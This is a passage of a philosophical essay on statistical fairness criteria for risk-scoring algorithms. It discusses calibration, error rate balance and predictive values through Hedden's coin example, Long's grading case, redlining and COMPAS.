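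The table also weakens the practical claim that officials will have no reason to consider race. An official who knows only the score has no such reason, but most judges can also see a defendant's age and sex, and race becomes informative again once an official knows these. Among 35-year-olds with a score of 8, the rate is 80% for black men and 100% for white men, and 80% for black women and 60% for white women.

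A defender can make the weaker claim that, on average, the scores of black people as a group match those of white people. Hu calls this "cold comfort" to someone whose own score is wrong. Hedden takes a middle position, asking whether a tool is unfair to individuals because of their group membership. He thinks a miscalibrated tool probably is. Hu replies that a tool combines many features of a person, and that no statistic can show whether it treated a woman badly because she is a woman.

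That seems right about what a statistic can prove. Still, if a score overstates black defendants' risk by 20 points on average, somebody should find out why, even though the figure doesn't identify the cause. Hu disputes the claim about what an individual's score means, but she allows that calibration might matter for other reasons, including as a diagnostic.

### Coins in two rooms

Hedden defends calibration mainly by elimination. He imagines people who each receive a coin at random and then go, also at random, into one of two rooms. Every coin has a label that correctly states its chance of landing heads. A simple algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. In this version, the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest:

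| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 people at 0.75; 9 get heads | 10 people at 0.6; 6 get heads |
| Predicted tails | 8 people at 0.125; 1 gets heads | 10 people at 0.4; 4 get heads |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| NPV | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

Hedden considers the algorithm perfectly fair, and no other could predict better. Its predictions depend only on the one feature that matters, not on the rooms. Yet it violates every statistical criterion he lists except calibration by group, ten of the eleven, even though the base rates are equal. He concludes that none of those ten is necessary for fairness.

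The coin example also violates conditional use accuracy equality, because Room A's coins lie further from the cut-off, which is the same reason outcome tests are misleading. A person who hears only the prediction "heads" should be 75% confident of it in Room A and 60% confident in Room B. The prediction therefore has a different evidential value in each room, although nobody has been treated unfairly. This is awkward for the argument from meaning, because Hedden objects to miscalibrated scores for exactly this kind of difference. He could answer that only the underlying score has to mean the same for everyone, and that the meaning of a coarse prediction made from it may vary. This answer is reasonable, but it defends test fairness for scores and gives up equal predictive values as a requirement for yes/no predictions.

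One objection is that the algorithm in the coin case can't be unfair because nothing is at stake. Hedden replies that we could add prizes and penalties without making the algorithm unfair to either room. He also points out that beliefs can wrong people even when nobody acts on them, as when someone disregards a witness because of her race.

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with three colleagues, including Michele Loi. They argue that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness criteria. The algorithm bases its prediction for each coin on that coin's own bias, whereas machine learning usually bases its prediction for a person on how other people behaved. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher changes the example to meet this objection. The coins now come from factory runs, each with its own bias, and the labels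 come from the past behaviour of other coins in the same run. The predictions decide who gets a scarce good that society has chosen to distribute by lottery. The algorithm still seems fair, even though it now learns from other coins and something is at stake.

Fleisher's version answers the objection as stated. But the factory runs are uniform, so no coin is misrepresented by the others. People with identical files can differ in ways that matter, so they may well have grounds to complain that the others misrepresent them.

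Hedden lists other differences between the rooms and real groups. Rooms have no history of oppression and don't affect how coins land. Real groups with equal base rates probably have fairly similar distributions of risk. These differences don't make the ten criteria necessary for fairness, since one fair case that violates them is enough to show that they aren't. But the differences do limit what an auditor can conclude. Random assignment would give two very large rooms nearly the same mix of coins, so a big gap in predictive values between large groups still needs an explanation.

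In a variation of the example, the coins have no labels, but every coin in Room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in Room B has a 30% chance. A calibrated score then has to use the room, so someone who thinks fairness requires both calibration and ignoring group membership has to give up one of them. Hedden would drop the requirement to ignore group membership.

### Filbert's grade

Error rate balance also fails in the coin case. Long argues against it directly, concentrating on false positive rates, which he thinks have no value as a measure of fairness when equalized. He therefore denies that the conflict between error rate balance and sufficiency involves a trade-off. Many writers instead treat the conflict as a choice between two kinds of fairness. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for instance, concludes that practitioners must choose an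 ethical trade-off to suit their context.

He imagines a teacher who grades two discussion sections. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1 and 20 in Section 2. In each section, 80% of the Bs are correct. So 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A in Section 1 get a B (10%), compared with 4 of the 10 in Section 2 (40%). Filbert, who wrote one of those four, complains that being in Section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade.

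Long answers that the teacher applied the same rubric to both sections and that a B carried a 20% risk of error in each, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1. Long argues that if a difference in some rate gives people no reason to prefer being in another group, it gives them no complaint of unfairness, and that if nobody has such a complaint, the difference isn't unfair.

Long's numbers meet only half of conditional use accuracy equality, because the As are right 90% of the time in Section 1 and 60% in Section 2. A modified example with 45 students per section can meet both halves. In Section 1, 15 papers deserve a B and the teacher gives 10 Bs. In Section 2, 30 papers deserve a B and the teacher gives 35. If 80% of each grade are right in both sections, 7% of A papers in Section 1 wrongly get a B, compared with 47% in Section 2, which is an even wider gap than the one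 that upset Filbert.

Long's argument then depends entirely on the claim that Filbert has no reason to prefer Section 1. This is true if his paper would have got the same grade there, but equal predictive values don't guarantee that. In Loi and colleagues' example of the Buddhist and Muslim students, each grade was equally reliable in the two groups, yet Muslim students almost always got an A. If the teacher was influenced by religion, a Buddhist who wrote an A paper had good reason to wish he were Muslim. Long's argument is therefore best read as a defence of applying one standard to everybody with the same evidence. A parole board that draws lots among low-risk men to equalise predictive values also abandons that standard.

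Long also argues against requiring equal false positive rates, using the example of a programme that gives cash to defendants at high risk of another arrest. Black defendants in Broward County have the higher base rate, so equalising false positive rates would mean setting a higher risk threshold for them than for white defendants. Long suspects that equal false positive rates look attractive in the COMPAS case only because the group with the higher base rate is also the disadvantaged one, and because a prediction of crime is harmful.

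He explains the appeal of equal false positive rates with the example of a caving trip that is dangerous for people over six feet tall. If the organiser knows everyone's height and has 120 places for 50 men and 100 women who are short enough, fairness calls for a lottery with the same odds for both sexes, which resembles equal false positive rates. But if she can only measure people's strides, which predict height equally well for men and women, a single cut-off turns away a larger share of the short men than of the short women, because more men have long strides. To equalise the shares, she would have to turn away women whose strides are no longer than those of men she accepts.

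### Calibrated scores that leave out information

Calibration can coexist with serious discrimination. Suppose half the members of a group have a 0.8 chance of repaying a loan and half have a 0.2 chance. A bank could tell the two halves apart but gives everyone in the group a score of 0.5. The score is calibrated, because half of the people who receive it would repay. But if the bank lends only to people who score at least 0.6, it refuses the whole group, including the half with a 0.8 chance of repaying.

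Checking the yes/no predictions might catch this. If a second group has the same mix of risks but the bank scores its members individually, the NPV is 80% in the second group and 50% in the first. A more careful bank could pass that check too. Suppose the first group has 500 people, and the bank correctly gives 100 of them a score of 0.8. It gives the other 400 a score of 0.2, although it could have found out that 80 of them have a 0.8 chance of repaying and 320 have a 0.05 chance. In total, 80 of the 400 would repay, so the score of 0.2 is calibrated. Both predictive values are now 80% in both groups, but the bank still turns away 80 people who are as reliable as the ones it accepts.

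Corbett-Davies and colleagues connect examples like these with redlining, the practice of basing loan decisions on coarse information, usually the neighbourhood, to refuse creditworthy members of minorities. Many of these people lived in areas with low average incomes, so a lender could reject them under a policy with no reference to race. Fleisher describes a version by the philosopher Benjamin Eva in which a bank scores people only by postcode. Black and white residents of the same postcode default at similar rates, so the score is calibrated by race even though the bank designed it to exclude black applicants.

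Leaving out information can also help a favoured group. In Corbett-Davies and colleagues' main example, 20% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and an official detains anyone whose risk is at least 30%. He scores black defendants at 10%, 20% or 40%, but scores every white defendant at 20%. Although the scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everybody, he detains some black defendants and no white ones. Whether vague scores help or harm a group depends on whether its average risk is below or above the cut-off.

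An auditor who has only scores and outcomes can't detect this. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a general method, which is to add random noise to one group's true risks and then fit a new model to the noisy figures. The new scores are calibrated but bunch around the group's average, just as they would if the original data had been poor. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had done this deliberately, but a standard model predicted violent crime in Broward County slightly better than COMPAS (an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73), so careless omissions are a realistic worry. They recommend inspecting the algorithm itself.

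Defenders of calibration mostly accept the point. Long distinguishes the demand that a procedure impose as little risk of error as possible from the demand that it not impose more risk on one group than on another without good reason. He thinks calibration is necessary for fairness when mistakes harm everyone equally, but never sufficient.

### The complaint of the wrongly flagged

Black defendants in Broward County who scored above 4 but had no new arrest could make the same complaint as Filbert, and Long gives them the same answer. If a score of 8 means an 80% chance of arrest, everyone with that score faces a 20% risk of error, whatever their race. A defendant whom a judge detains needlessly can complain that the judge made a mistake, but not that his race made the mistake more likely.

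The defendant can reject the comparison with everybody who has his score, most of whom the police did arrest again. His complaint is about how needless detention is distributed among people like himself, who would have stayed out of trouble. Equal predictive values don't address that complaint. Long replies that nobody can identify these people on the day of the hearing, so a judge can only treat them fairly in light of what she knows. This is a good defence of the judge, but it is less convincing as a defence of a system whose operators know in advance which community most of the needlessly detained people will come from.

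Fleisher gives the complaint more weight. He thinks that in decisions about detention, who suffers needless imprisonment matters much more than whether scores are equally informative. He also argues that unjust social conditions cause the difference in base rates, and that a tool that reproduces this difference adds to the injustice. Long partly agrees. He accepts that when many people from one community are jailed needlessly, each further mistake may do more damage, which could justify a higher cut-off for that community. He and Fleisher could therefore support the same policy in Broward County, but Long's reason would be the harm that detention does, and he would want evidence of that harm.

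Equal predictive values have a possible defence in terms of how people fare. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) works out when sufficiency amounts to equal average benefit for people who have equal claims. Let $D$ be the decision and let $w_{dy}$ be the benefit to someone who gets decision $d$ and has outcome $y$. Among people who get a "yes", the average benefit in group $a$ is

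$$E(U\mid D=1,A=a)=w_{10}+\text{PPV}_a\,(w_{11}-w_{10}).$$

If the benefits are the same in every group and $w_{11}$ differs from $w_{10}$, these averages are equal exactly when the PPVs are. The same reasoning gives equal NPVs if $w_{01}$ differs from $w_{00}$. This derivation is more flexible than Loi and colleagues', in which the benefit was the outcome itself.

For loans, the condition for PPV is plausible, because borrowers who repay usually fare better than borrowers who default. The condition for NPV is doubtful, because a refused applicant may fare the same whether or not she would have repaid. In that case, average benefits among refused applicants are equal whatever the NPVs are. The derivation also assumes that people who get the same decision have equal claims, which someone wrongly flagged by a tool would dispute.

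Another response, from Nielsen and Stewart (2024) in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, is to replace calibration with a weaker condition called Spanning, which is compatible with error rate balance even when base rates differ. Spanning requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest predictions for that group (*Spanning in and Spacing out?*, 2024). But under Spanning, a score of 0.6 could mean a 50% risk for men and a 70% risk for women, so the parole officer would again have a reason to consider sex.

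### Treating the criteria as evidence

Fleisher concludes that no statistical criterion, including calibration, is necessary or sufficient for fairness. In his own counterexample to calibration, a city has to decide which houses to treat for lead paint. Treatment is cheap, missing a house with lead could poison a child, and black homeowners are more likely to have lead in their homes. The city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. A score of 10 therefore corresponds to a higher risk of lead for black homeowners than for white homeowners, but nobody has a reasonable complaint.

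Fleisher also imagines a college whose scores favour black applicants to redress past injustice. A black applicant who scores 7 is then less likely to graduate than a white applicant who scores 7. Fleisher thinks affirmative action can be fair, and he sees nothing wrong with this difference.

Defenders of calibration can reply that a 10 for every house looks like a decision to treat every house rather than an estimate of risk, and that the college could get the same result from a calibrated score with different cut-offs. Hedden insists on this distinction between predictions and decisions. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, objects that in hiring, people don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

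Eva's counterexample avoids the reply, because its scores really are predictions. An insurer scores drivers only by their credit records, and the four groups below are equally large:

| | Score | Accident rate, young | Accident rate, old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good credit | 5% | 3.75% | 2.5% |
| Bad credit | 10% | 3.75% | 5% |

Old drivers with good credit are safer than young drivers with the same score, and old drivers with bad credit are more dangerous. These errors cancel out, so Eva judges the tool fair to both ages. Hu doubts this because credit records don't predict young drivers' risk, so the insurer has no reason to separate them by credit. Old drivers with good credit also pay too much, and will take little comfort from other old drivers paying too little.

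Fleisher proposes treating the criteria as evidence. A suspect's fingerprints on a weapon are evidence of guilt, although murderers can wear gloves and innocent people can own the weapon. Similarly, unequal predictive values can be evidence of unfairness without constituting it. An auditor should first ask what fairness requires in the case and what is known about its causes, then work out what results a fair system would produce. If a credit score is meant to help consumers judge whether they can afford a loan, we would expect it to be equally informative for black and white users, and a difference would probably mean that something is wrong.

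Hedden agrees that violations of the criteria he rejects can be evidence of unfairness, and that the strength of this evidence depends on how many clear and unclear cases each group contains. The same is true of passing a test, which can be evidence of fairness. Liu and colleagues showed that ordinary training tends to produce calibration by group, so many unfair systems will also pass a calibration test. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of fair systems and 80% of unfair ones are calibrated. If a system is equally likely to be fair or unfair before the test, passing raises the probability that it is fair to only 54%, whereas failing raises the probability that it is unfair to 80%.

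The proposal handles the counterexamples well, but it can't settle disputes about what fairness is. Fleisher thinks that COMPAS's unequal false positive rates outweigh the evidence from its calibration. Long thinks those rates have no direct bearing on fairness, though he accepts that they can be a symptom of unfairness elsewhere. They disagree about what judges owe defendants, not about the statistics.

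Some philosophers hold instead that each criterion is necessary for fairness in the right context. Fleisher attributes this view to Loi and colleagues and to Loi and Heitz's *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022). He objects that counterexamples are easy to build even within a single context. Loi and colleagues applied error rate balance to a programme that pays families to keep children in school. If the school directs more of the money to black students to redress past wrongs, the error rates will differ, but Fleisher thinks the programme is still fair. This example will be less convincing to anyone who rejects affirmative action.

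His view also has consequences for people who build systems. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) observes that researchers have studied when particular fairness criteria are justified but largely neglected the morality of the techniques used to satisfy them. Fleisher warns against what he calls news management, changing the evidence without changing what it is evidence of. Raising white defendants' scores until the false positive rates match would not help black defendants. Equalising predictive values can be just as pointless, as when the parole board draws lots among low-risk men.
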